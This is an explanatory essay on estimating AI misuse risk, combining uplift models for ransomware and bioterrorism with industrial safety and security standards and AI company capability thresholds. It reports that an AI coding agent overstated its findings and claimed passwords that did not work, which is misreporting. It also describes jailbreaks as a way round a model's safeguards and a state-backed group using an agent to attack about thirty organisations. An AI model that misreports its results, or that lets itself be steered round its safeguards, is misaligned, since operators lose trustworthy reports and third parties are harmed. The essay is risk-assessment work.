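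The baseline assumes that AI gives attackers no significant help. Its estimates come from historical rates and case reports, and an outside expert reviews each one. To test whether the review catches mistakes, the modellers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario before sending it out. The reviewer challenged all three, which is a good result, but the test was very small.

The modellers use benchmark scores as a proxy for an AI system's effect on real attacks. Controlled trials that compare people with and without AI would be better evidence, but they cost more and become outdated with each new model.

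The experts estimate each factor for attackers who have a hypothetical AI system that can solve benchmark tasks only up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

The modellers put the factors into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each one depends on those that feed into it. The benchmark score feeds into the attack steps, the counts and the damage. Steps and alternative routes combine as in the five-stage example above, except that the modellers also allow for an attacker who must commit to one route. If a thief can get data out through the network or through an insider, and each route works 40% of the time, trying both gives a 64% chance of success. A thief who can't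 risk exposure by trying both has a 40% chance.

A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the network many times. Each run draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Because each run uses a single expert, the total reflects any pessimism that expert shows across the factors. The runs produce a distribution of expected annual harm, which supports statements such as "there is a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

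Simulation matters because multiplying the most likely values gives the wrong expected harm. For counts, the modellers use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. With a range of 1 to 40 actors and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. Using 10 instead would by itself understate the expected harm by about a quarter.

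### The three kinds of uplift as formulas

Let N be the number of actors, A the attempts each makes per year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the damage from a success. The expected annual harm is:

R = N × A × p × D

N × A is W, p is P, and D is C. There is no separate factor for F. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues define two of the three uplifts as ratios to the baseline:

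Efficacy uplift = p(AI) / p(baseline)

Volume uplift = [N(AI) × A(AI)] / [N(baseline) × A(baseline)]

For single values, the ratio of the two risks is efficacy uplift × volume uplift × the ratio of damages. In the invented example above, an efficacy uplift of 5 and a volume uplift of 2 together give the tenfold rise in risk.

Target uplift has no such formula, so the study compares pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in the size of the victim and looks at whether AI brings more actors and more successful attacks to the larger one. On the risk graph, such a shift would appear as a higher W for a hazard whose C was already high. The ratios are also undefined for an attack that nobody attempts today. If amateur hackers never target uranium processing plants, the baseline count is zero, and calculating volume uplift would mean dividing by zero. Murray and colleagues regard this as a different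 modelling problem because it requires an absolute number. The risk graph requires an absolute number for every hazard, including familiar ones.

The study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system and leaves out safeguards. It could account for them by adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Leaving them out suits the risk graph, which also estimates risk before the protective system acts. The extra factor would correspond to the protective system's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

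### Nine scenarios, and one that human experts estimated

The cyber study grades attackers on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The scale runs from OC1 (amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000) to OC5 (the top units of leading states).

| Attackers | Attack | Estimated change in risk with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateurs (OC1) | phishing and altered invoices | up, by the most of the nine |
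| One to three criminals (OC2) | data theft with bought passwords | up |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | phishing for passwords to sell | up |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | flooding a company's servers with traffic | up |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | ransomware against small firms | up |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | ransomware against large firms | down |
| Cyber-capable state institutions (OC4) | sabotage of a regional electricity utility | up |
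| Cyber-capable state institutions (OC4) | sabotage of a multi-state electricity utility | up |
| Top state units (OC5) | espionage against a weapons maker | down |

Human experts estimated uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked these answers for implausible values.

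Both the human experts and the language model estimated the small-firm scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound in the total, so the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the model's. If the experts are nearer the truth, the model's estimates for the other eight scenarios probably understate volume uplift.

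"The AI of late 2025" is also an approximation. One of the two benchmarks, BountyBench, consists of real software vulnerabilities, and the study ranks 47 of them by difficulty. The best system on record had found five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The method needs a single difficulty level, so the modellers add these ranks to get 113, then find the longest run of ranks starting from 1 whose sum stays below 113, which is 1 to 14. The simulation therefore treats the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder, although it had failed twelve of those tasks and solved three harder ones.

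At this level of capability, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. When the modellers assumed an AI system that solved every task in both benchmarks, the estimates rose again. They saw no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

No single factor dominated either. To measure each factor's contribution, the study takes the logarithm of the factor's ratio to its baseline. In the invented example, the doubling of actors accounts for 30% of the tenfold increase, and the fivefold rise in the chance of success accounts for 70%. These logarithms are the exponents that the risk graph adds when moving from class to class. The number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any of the nine scenarios. The language model's explanations for this included the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure.

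The two falls deserve some suspicion. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But the modellers also found that the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean unintentionally. The earlier range of 1 to 40 actors, with a most likely value of 10, has a mean of 13.5. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 12 and gives a range of 8 to 16, the mean falls to 12, so the expected harm falls even though the estimator predicted more attackers.

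Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but they consider the results useful for comparing risks and judging the direction of change.

### One ransomware scenario in detail

The appendix to the cyber study gives the full baseline for ransomware against small firms. The attackers are groups of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operation. They break in through a known flaw in a web application, steal data, encrypt the victim's files and demand about $100,000.

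| Factor | Parameter | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | W | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | W | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Breaking in | P | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running their own code | P | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Getting administrator rights | P | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | P | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | P | 50% | 65% | 80% |
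| Collecting data | P | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | P | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the data out | P | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | P | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | P | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The study sets the success rate of two earlier steps, scanning for victims and acquiring tools, at 100%. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year, each with a 6.4% chance of getting through the encryption step and a 1.9% chance of also ending in payment. That makes about 130 successful break-ins a year, of which 38 produce a ransom.

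To reach the figure of ten groups, the modellers start with the eight largest ransomware operations and assume that together they have 700 affiliates, the groups or individuals who carry out the attacks. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups and that 40% of those go after firms of the right size, which leaves 80. About 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten. For the share that both steal and encrypt data, the modellers chose the most usable of several conflicting statistics. They changed the assumed fractions to get a low count of 1 and a high count of 40.

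They reach attempts per group by three routes:

- **Labour.** An average attempt takes about five person-days. With six of the ten people working on attacks, that would allow six attempts a week, which the modellers halve for realism. This gives 150 a year.
- **Past successes.** Court records and victim counts suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. At a 10% success rate, a group of ten makes 350 attempts.
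- **Income.** A group that wants one paid ransom a month, with a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of payment, needs 400 attempts.

They settle on 200, giving the most weight to labour. The second route is shakier than it looks. One of its sources is LockBit, a ransomware operation with about 2,500 victims over four years and 190 affiliates, which makes about three victims per affiliate per year. But the study elsewhere defines an affiliate as the whole group. If that holds for LockBit's affiliates, three successes a year at 10% means 30 attempts per group, less than a tenth of 350. (Two convicted LockBit affiliates managed four to six successes a year each, which fits the higher figure better.)

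The definition of an attempt matters even more. The appendix quotes a count of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 individual attackers in the model. A count that high probably includes every phishing email or automated scan, whereas an attempt in the study is only an actual exploit against a chosen victim. A team that took W from the broad count and P from the study's narrower definition would overstate the risk by a factor of hundreds or more.

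If the errors in the two counts are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the high end of W is about 60 times the low end, which is nearly two W classes and so nearly two SILs. The same calculation for the nine technical steps gives a factor of about 12 for P, or one SIL. Most of the uncertainty is in the counts, even in a scenario for which police, security companies and criminals on their own websites all publish data.

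### From an uplift result to expected deaths

In the GovAI paper *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) starts from a different kind of evidence. He asks what would follow if a controlled trial found that AI enables 10% more science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. He also assumes that AI can help write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. His estimate covers individuals or very small groups who want to start an epidemic. It excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax.

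His model multiplies six parameters, with separate values for three groups of people. Worldwide, he counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
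| Could make it, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would be caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

An attack then has a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people. The results below are Righetti's stated figures, which the rounded inputs in the table don't exactly reproduce. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

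Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's but somewhat lower, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it, and deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Both sets of estimates have very wide ranges. Righetti's 90% interval for the annual chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without AI.

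John Halstead and Luca Righetti do similar work in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025), which covers malicious programs that copy themselves between machines. The Murray team's methodology paper describes both GovAI reports as attempts to turn hypothetical benchmark and trial results into estimates of catastrophic risk.

Righetti's parameters fit the risk graph, but W depends heavily on who is counted. If everyone who would try counts, and people without the skills try at the same rate as people with them, his baseline inputs imply about 2.6 attempts a year. If only people who could actually make the virus count, the inputs imply about 0.017, or one in 60 years. The first reading gives a high W and a tiny P, and the second does the reverse. Righetti's product is the same either way, but the two values of W are more than two classes apart, so the graph can treat the readings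 as differently as it treats serious and half-hearted attempts. A team that borrows numbers from such a model should therefore check what the model counts before picking a class.

### How good are the counts?

Testers have at least some evidence for estimating success rates, because they can watch people or AI systems attempt many of the steps. They have much less evidence for estimating the number of actors and attempts.

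In the cyber study, the nine experts' estimates of quantities varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread in quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while the spread in probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. In the ransomware scenario, even perfect AI help could raise the 6.4% chance of technical success only about 16-fold, but an expert could predict a hundred times as many attackers. This explanation is reasonable, but the user of a risk graph still has to pick a W class from these widely varying estimates.

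The experts also did not reliably know how uncertain they were. The study compared how far each expert was from the group's average with how wide a range that expert gave. An expert who knows that eight colleagues disagree should give a wide range. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were outliers without showing much extra doubt. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to raise, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

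Failed attacks mostly go unrecorded. Criminals publicise their successes, and victims often say nothing, either to protect their reputation or because they never noticed. The modellers therefore had to estimate the number of attempts by dividing recorded successes by an assumed success rate, so an error in P causes the opposite error in W. If the true rate of technical success is 5% and not 10%, the estimate of 350 attempts becomes 700. The product of P and W stays the same because it equals the recorded number of successes. The errors cancel in the estimate of expected harm, but a team that takes W from such a calculation should take P from the same source.

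The rarest attacks have no past successes from which to estimate a rate, and Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks gives only an upper bound. If attacks happen independently at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which drops below 5% once λT exceeds about 3. Fifty years without an attack would therefore put the upper bound at about 3/50, or 6% a year, and provide little evidence about lower rates. On Righetti's central estimates, the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic is 93% at the baseline rate and 61% at the rate with AI. Ruling out the higher rate would take about 300 years without one. A developer that relied on experience to learn whether AI had raised the risk sevenfold would either wait a very long time or learn it from an epidemic.

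More laboratory data would fix only part of this. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts say uncertain biological data, varying conditions and the hands-on knowledge that laboratory work requires make AI uplift hard to quantify, which makes credible baselines harder to set. Those difficulties concern P. A better laboratory study won't show how many people would want to start an epidemic.

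Data on attempts are best for frequent crimes such as ransomware, but for these W is so high that IEC 61508's low demand mode no longer applies. The risk graph's PFD bands suit attacks attempted less than once a year, for which attempt counts rest largely on judgement.

### When agents do the work

All of these models start from a count of people. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each campaign.

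In the ransomware scenario, the modellers gave most weight to labour as the limit on attempts, at about five person-days each. If agents did 80 to 90% of that work, the same six people could make 750 to 1,500 attempts a year instead of 150. That five- to tenfold increase would raise W by up to a full class without any change in the number of actors, even though attempts per actor was never the largest contributor in the cyber study.

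The number of actors could even stop limiting W, as Anterola and colleagues suggest for attacks at machine speed. Something else would then limit it, such as computing power, access to the AI model, or the number of ransoms a group can negotiate before the police find it. A forecaster would have to estimate whichever limit attackers would reach first.

GTG-1002 is evidence that one skilled group can do more with AI, but it doesn't show that the size of the group has become irrelevant. People chose the targets, and there were about thirty, which is few for software that can work around the clock. Anthropic also reports that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Attacks that require laboratory work still need a person for each attempt.

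In the cyber study, the language model simulating experts predicted that AI with the capabilities of late 2025 would lower the risk from top-level state espionage, partly because the tools would hinder attackers. In the campaign, a state-backed group apparently found such tools worth using, which is a reason to take the predicted fall in risk less seriously than the predicted rises. The comparison is loose, because the modelled scenario involves a different technique and possibly a more capable attacker, and the false passwords are the kind of hindrance the model predicted.

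Estimates of attempts and success rates depend on whether they count campaigns or attacks. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of targets, from an attack on a single target. GTG-1002 can be counted as one successful campaign or as about thirty attacks, a few of which succeeded. Either count can work on a risk graph, as long as C, the consequence parameter, is rated for the same unit.

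### The modellers' replies

The modellers mostly agree with the complaint that their inputs are guesses, and say this is why they publish ranges, reasons and step-by-step estimates. A reader who thinks there are 100 relevant ransomware groups rather than ten can find that estimate in the appendix and change it. Righetti has put his model online so that readers can enter their own assumptions. Murray and colleagues point out that safety practice in nuclear power and aviation took decades to mature, as people refined the methods and learned from failures. They offer their own estimates as a first version for others to criticise and improve.

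Murray and colleagues' answer to the problem of checking the models is only partly convincing. In the methodology paper, they plan to register predictions before new uplift trials and compare them with the results. They also give a forecast that outsiders could test. In one of their scenarios, each ransomware group carries out many more attacks that combine theft and encryption once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect companies that track such attacks to see the rise. They concede that attributing a change to AI will be hard, because the models and the attacks are both changing quickly. Ransomware will at least produce data to check the forecast against, but the 300-year calculation above still applies to epidemics.

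A better defence for the rare cases is that ratios may be more reliable than levels. If Righetti has overestimated the number of would-be attackers by a factor of ten in both columns, the risk still rises sevenfold. A ratio is enough to decide which capability to worry about first, but reading a SIL from the graph requires the absolute number of added deaths. The modellers therefore need a different argument for estimating levels.

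A wide range of estimates may still settle a decision. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that society would tolerate one added death a year from lone attackers who start epidemics with a model's help. Righetti's central estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year then calls for a risk reduction factor of 12,000, which is SIL 4. Subtracting the low end of his baseline range from the low end of his range with AI gives very roughly 1,000 added deaths, which is at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The same subtraction for his reviewers gives about 450, which is SIL 2. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 25, but at that tolerable risk, even the lowest would require a safeguard that fails no more than about once in 450 attempts.

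## The case for rating attackers and barriers without estimating a rate

A requirement of one failure in 450 attempts means little without a defensible count of the attempts. Many engineers who protect industrial control systems against hackers set requirements from a description of the attacker they expect and the obstacles in the attacker's way, without counting attempts. They faced the same difficulty that AI misuse presents, because the risk graph needs a frequency and nobody can look up how often a person will decide to do harm.

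### Where the safety standards send deliberate attack

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* (Peter Bernard Ladkin, 2017) collects the relevant clauses. Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508's Part 1 requires a team to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including equipment faults and malevolent or unauthorised action. If such action is reasonably foreseeable, the team should carry out a security threats analysis. If the team has identified threats, it should then analyse the system's vulnerabilities to specify security requirements, under clause 7.5.2.2. The notes for both steps refer to IEC 62443, a separate series of standards on the security of industrial control systems.

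A foreseeable attacker therefore doesn't raise W on the risk graph. The team assesses the attacker in a different analysis, which produces a list of security requirements and no SIL.

In IEC's drafting, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so both clauses only recommend the extra analysis. Clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511 uses "shall", so the plant must assess the security of its safety system, describe the threats and their consequences, and determine what further risk reduction it needs. The assessment must also include the likelihood of the security events. This counts against the claim that the safety standards leave no room for the frequency of attacks, although the clause doesn't specify what form the likelihood should take.

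Ladkin thinks the clauses are too weak in any case. IEC 61508 calls for analysis and documentation but no particular protective action, and he doubts it would have removed the vulnerabilities investigators found in nuclear power plants, where operators charged their phones from control room computers. IEC has since published guidance on using the two standards together, in *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019). Its specification *Safety of machinery* (2023) still treats security risk assessment under its own heading.

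### Security levels

IEC 62443 defines four security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker that a system must withstand.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | simple | low | generic | low |
| SL 3 | sophisticated | moderate | specific to control systems | moderate |
| SL 4 | sophisticated | extended | specific to control systems | high |

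Each level has a list of measures. For logging in, SL 1 requires the system to identify its users, SL 2 requires a unique identity for each one, SL 3 adds a second proof of identity for anyone connecting from an untrusted network, and SL 4 extends that to every network. The definitions don't include the number of attackers of each kind or how often they try.

Logging in is one of seven groups of requirements. The others cover what users may do, the integrity of the system, the confidentiality of data, restrictions on data flow, response to events and the availability of resources. Engineers can set a different numerical level for each group, because an outsider reading a pressure trip's data does much less harm than an outsider changing it. Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik (2019), in *Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity*, explain that IEC 62443 also distinguishes the level the engineers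 want, the level a device could provide if properly configured, and the level it reaches in use.

Braband (2017) warns in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* that the four security levels (SLs) do not simply match the four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL limits how often a safety function may fail, while an SL describes the attackers a system must resist. The two overlap at the lowest level, because SL 1 concerns accidental violations and safety engineers already have to guard against operator error and foreseeable misuse. Braband counts 41 requirements at SL 1 and finds that railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them.

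### Braband's case against a probability

Safety engineers can often rely on statistics and experience, but Braband argues that security engineers can't, because the threat may change as soon as someone discovers a new vulnerability. He adds that targeted attacks aren't random. A person chooses to make them, and they succeed because of a design flaw, so both the trigger and the weakness are systematic. Subjective probabilities are also hard to defend in an approval process. A business may act on its own best guess about an uncertain risk, but a safety authority has to approve a railway signalling system.

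His best evidence is a draft of IEC 62443-3-2 from August 2015, which tried to calculate security levels from risk. The draft rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplied them to get a risk R between 1 and 25. It set the tolerable risk at 4 and computed the required level as:

SL = the whole-number part of (R/4 − 1/4), up to a maximum of 4

A likely event with a major impact scores 4 × 4 = 16, which gives 3.75 and so SL 3. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, objects that the draft never justified the tolerable value of 4, and that it turned the SL into a risk reduction factor when the rest of IEC 62443 defines it by the type of attacker. His main objection is to the multiplication. The ratings only put the classes in order, so they don't establish that an impact of 4 is twice as bad as an impact of 2. Letters would order the classes just as well, but a calculation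 such as B × C / 4 would be meaningless.

The error matters most for rare catastrophes. Suppose each class stands for a factor of ten, as on the risk graph. A remote chance (1) of a critical impact (5) then carries the same risk as a possible event (3) of moderate impact (3), because the classes add up to six in both cases. The draft scores them 5 and 9, which gives SL 1 for the catastrophe and SL 2 for the moderate event. A possible event (3) of minor impact (2) carries a tenth of the catastrophe's risk but also scores higher, at 6.

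The IEC committee voted the draft down and restarted the work. The risk graph avoids this error because it adds steps instead of multiplying ratings. But adding is correct only if the classes are calibrated, and calibrating W requires the frequencies that Braband thinks are missing.

A German railway guideline from 2015, which Braband describes, rates the attacker directly.

| | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
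|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| System-specific know-how | SL 3 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| Extended know-how | SL 3 | SL 4 | SL 4 |

The required security level (SL) rises faster with an attacker's resources than with their know-how, since a rich attacker can buy skills. It then drops by one if the attacker has to come to the site, if the railway could trace the attacker, or if the attack could do only limited damage to safety, and by no more than one even if all three hold. For example, a signalling system needs SL 3 if a group with medium resources and common know-how could attack it remotely without being traced, but SL 2 if the group would have to break into a building first. Raters don't score motivation separately, because it depends on where the attacker can attack from and on the chance of being identified.

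This small decision table has no W. The railway operator and the safety authority have to decide which attackers the system must withstand.

### A SIL checked against a security level

A group at Gdańsk University of Technology in Poland has tried to account for attackers while keeping the SIL. The earlier version of its method, described in *Security aspects in functional safety analysis* (Barnert, Kosmowski and colleagues, 2014), adds a parameter to the risk graph for how well the control system is secured. Poor security raises the required SIL, on the grounds that malicious action makes a dangerous event more frequent. The security rating stands in for a higher demand rate, so nobody has to estimate that rate.

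The later version also applies the security rating to the finished system. Śliwiński, Kosmowski and Piesik (2019), in *Current Issues of Functional Safety and Cybersecurity Analysis*, work through a petrochemical installation that needs protection against overpressure. The risk graph gives SIL 3. The protective system has three pressure sensors, of which two must agree, a network, a safety controller, and two valves, either of which can do the job. Their calculation adds up the failure probabilities:

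| Part | Average PFD |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensors | 0.0000446 |
| Network | 0.00035 |
| Safety controller | 0.000307 |
| Valves | 0.0000822 |
| Whole system | 0.000784 |

The total is below 0.001, so the system meets SIL 3 for random failures. The engineers then look up how much of that they may claim, which depends on the SL and on how far the system relies on communication links outside the plant.

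| Security level achieved | Some data may travel over outside links | Most data travels over outside links |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| SL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| SL 3 or SL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

If most data travels over outside links, the plant needs at least SL 3 to claim the SIL 3 that its hazard requires, even if it buys a better valve.

This procedure doesn't include an attack rate, but its table of deductions implies one. Claiming only SIL 1 means treating the PFD as at least 0.01. Random failures account for less than 0.001 of that, so the deduction amounts to assuming that attackers have disabled the protection on at least 0.9% of demands. Śliwiński and colleagues don't derive the deductions from any data on attacks, and they apply the same ones however often hackers probe the plant.

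Kosmowski and colleagues apply a similar cap to a door lock on a production line for tyre cord, and Braband's objection applies to how they combine the seven security ratings. The ratings of 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2 average 2.43, which rounds to SL 2, just enough for the door lock. However, an average hides the weakest point, which is what intruders look for. A system with SL 4 in six groups and SL 1 for logging in would average 3.57 and be rated SL 4, although someone with simple means might be able to log in. Kosmowski and colleagues do allow unequal weights, and they offer an alternative rule based on the dominant requirements, which avoids averaging.

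### A product that works as designed

In the Gdańsk cases, the attacker breaks or deceives equipment meant to prevent an accident, and the harm comes from the plant. Someone who misuses an AI model sends requests to a product, receives the kind of answers it was built to give, and uses them somewhere else. If the developer has installed no safeguard, nobody has broken into anything, and a security engineer checking the seven groups of requirements would find no violation.

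Security levels do fit attacks on the safeguard itself, because a person who tries to jailbreak a model is attacking a protective system. A developer could rate that person on something like the railway table. An anonymous user on the other side of the world with a dangerous goal qualifies for none of the three reductions.

Attackers are hard to rate because the rating has to cover two unrelated skills, jailbreaking the model and carrying out the harmful task, and an attacker may have only one of them. A capable biologist, for example, may be bad at jailbreaking. Attackers can also get the missing skill from someone else, and a jailbreak is especially easy to pass on because it may be only a piece of text. A developer that rates attackers once, by their general sophistication, will probably underestimate an amateur who has copied a good jailbreak.

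Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk* (2017), has a category that comes closer. He separates internal malicious action, which modifies a system, from external malicious action, which exploits services the system offers to everyone while it responds as its designers specified. His example of external action is a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with requests it would normally answer. Misusing an unprotected model is external in the same sense. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the user hasn't altered the software, yet the model does something its developer tried to prevent.

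### Motivation as a social condition

Ladkin objects to the word "probability" itself. A design flaw that nobody knows about will cause harm only when something triggers it by accident, and engineers can reasonably estimate how often that will happen. Once someone can trigger the flaw on purpose, the chance of harm depends on whether a sufficiently skilled person wants to. Ladkin asks how probable it is that this person has just quarrelled with a lover and feels like wrecking something. He regards this as a social condition that can change considerably while the engineering stays the same, so he thinks it has no place in an engineering estimate.

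One of his examples shows how unstable a rate can be. A safety analysis assumes, based on experience, that an electrical protection device malfunctions once a year. An intruder who gets in through a smart meter can make the device malfunction every day. That is a 365-fold increase, or more than two classes of W, with no change to the device itself.

Instead of estimating a probability, Ladkin rates how far a vulnerability has moved towards use. He calls this kind of risk "possibilistic" because it depends on what an attacker has available rather than on how likely the attack is.

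| Level | State of the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| 1 | nobody knows of it |
| 2 | somebody knows of it, but nobody has an exploit, meaning a way to use it |
| 3 | an exploit exists |
| 4 | a means exists of getting the exploit into this particular system |
| 5 | the exploit is in place and only has to run |

An engineer combines the level with the severity of the hazard, whether the action is internal or external, and whether a person has to trigger it. The scale stops at level 3 for external actions because the attacker has nothing to install. Patching the flaw or adding a safety function that makes the outcome less severe lowers the risk.

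### A ladder for a misuse route

A similar scale could describe a misuse route, meaning a way a model's help would let someone carry out a particular attack. Ladkin's own scale would stop at level 3, which is right for a model with no safeguards. If a model has safeguards, the levels have to include their state. The version below is a sketch, and nobody appears to have tested anything like it.

| Level | State of the misuse route |
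|---|---|
| 1 | nobody has noticed that the model might help with this attack |
| 2 | people suspect it might, but nobody has shown that it gets anyone past a bottleneck |
| 3 | tests or real cases show that it does, and nobody has a way round the safeguards |
| 4 | a way round the safeguards exists, and a few people have it |
| 5 | anyone can get the help, because the method is public or the model runs without safeguards |

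If a trial shows that a model gets novices through a laboratory step they used to fail, the route is at level 3. It rises to level 4 if a tester finds a universal jailbreak and reports it privately, and to level 5 if somebody posts the method on a forum. If the developer then blocks the method, the route returns to level 3. None of these judgements requires a count of would-be attackers, and testers can check most of them. With an open-weight model whose safeguards users can remove, the route goes straight from level 2 to level 5 when a trial shows that the model helps, and the developer cannot lower the level with a patch.

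A developer could pair the level with C and decide, for example, that no route in the worst class may stay at level 4 for more than a month. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer sets itself the same limit.

The sketch differs from Ladkin's scale, whose levels describe one vulnerability at a time, with each step presupposing the one before. In misuse, the capability and the way round the safeguards develop separately. A universal jailbreak therefore moves every route at level 3 to level 4 at once, and an assessment that lists the routes separately makes them look more independent than they are. The scale also leaves out the rest of the attack. Two routes can both be at level 5 even if one still requires a material that almost nobody can obtain, so a team would also need P or a rating of the remaining bottlenecks.

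### Capability thresholds at the AI companies

AI companies already work in roughly this way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well.

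Anthropic's equivalents for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage, and its example threat actor is a team with moderate resources and expert support.

These definitions specify a severity, a kind of attacker and a bottleneck that the model removes. In the risk graph's terms, they fix C and describe a change in P, but they leave out W, since none of them includes how many such attackers exist or how often they would try.

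In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, and it limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group. The number of criminals probably changed little in those seven months, and OpenAI didn't have to work out whether it had. The February precaution resembles IEC's worst-case rule for W, but OpenAI assumed the worst about the model and made no assumption about attackers.

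Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) shows the limits of defining risk by a threshold. According to the card, Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors but doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require an estimate of how many more attacks the uplift would lead to.

### Can a rating be compared with a tolerable risk?

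A tolerable risk is an amount of harm per year, but neither "SL 3" nor "High" specifies a yearly rate. A capability threshold requires the same protection whether ten people or a hundred would misuse the model. In the earlier invented example, that difference changed the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Murray and colleagues criticize if-then policies for this reason. A company using such a threshold also can't say when a further safeguard would stop being worth its cost.

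The ratings also contain unstated judgements about frequency. Raters following the German guideline consider a realistic type of attacker. An operator that protects a rural signal box to SL 2 has in effect decided that SL 4 attackers will almost never target one. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in clause 7.4.2.3 is itself a crude estimate of likelihood. The modellers' demand that such estimates be written down applies here too.

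Supporters of rating argue that an estimated rate of attempts can be badly wrong. In the same invented example, with 18 added deaths a year and a tolerable 0.06, the safeguard needs a risk reduction factor of anywhere from 3 to 30,000 if the true rate could be a hundred times lower or higher than the estimate. That range runs from less than SIL 1 to SIL 4, so the risk graph gives the team no guidance, yet whichever SIL the team writes down will still look like the result of an analysis. Braband calls the calculation in the draft standard dangerous because it implies an accuracy it doesn't have and relieves its users of thinking about security in qualitative terms.

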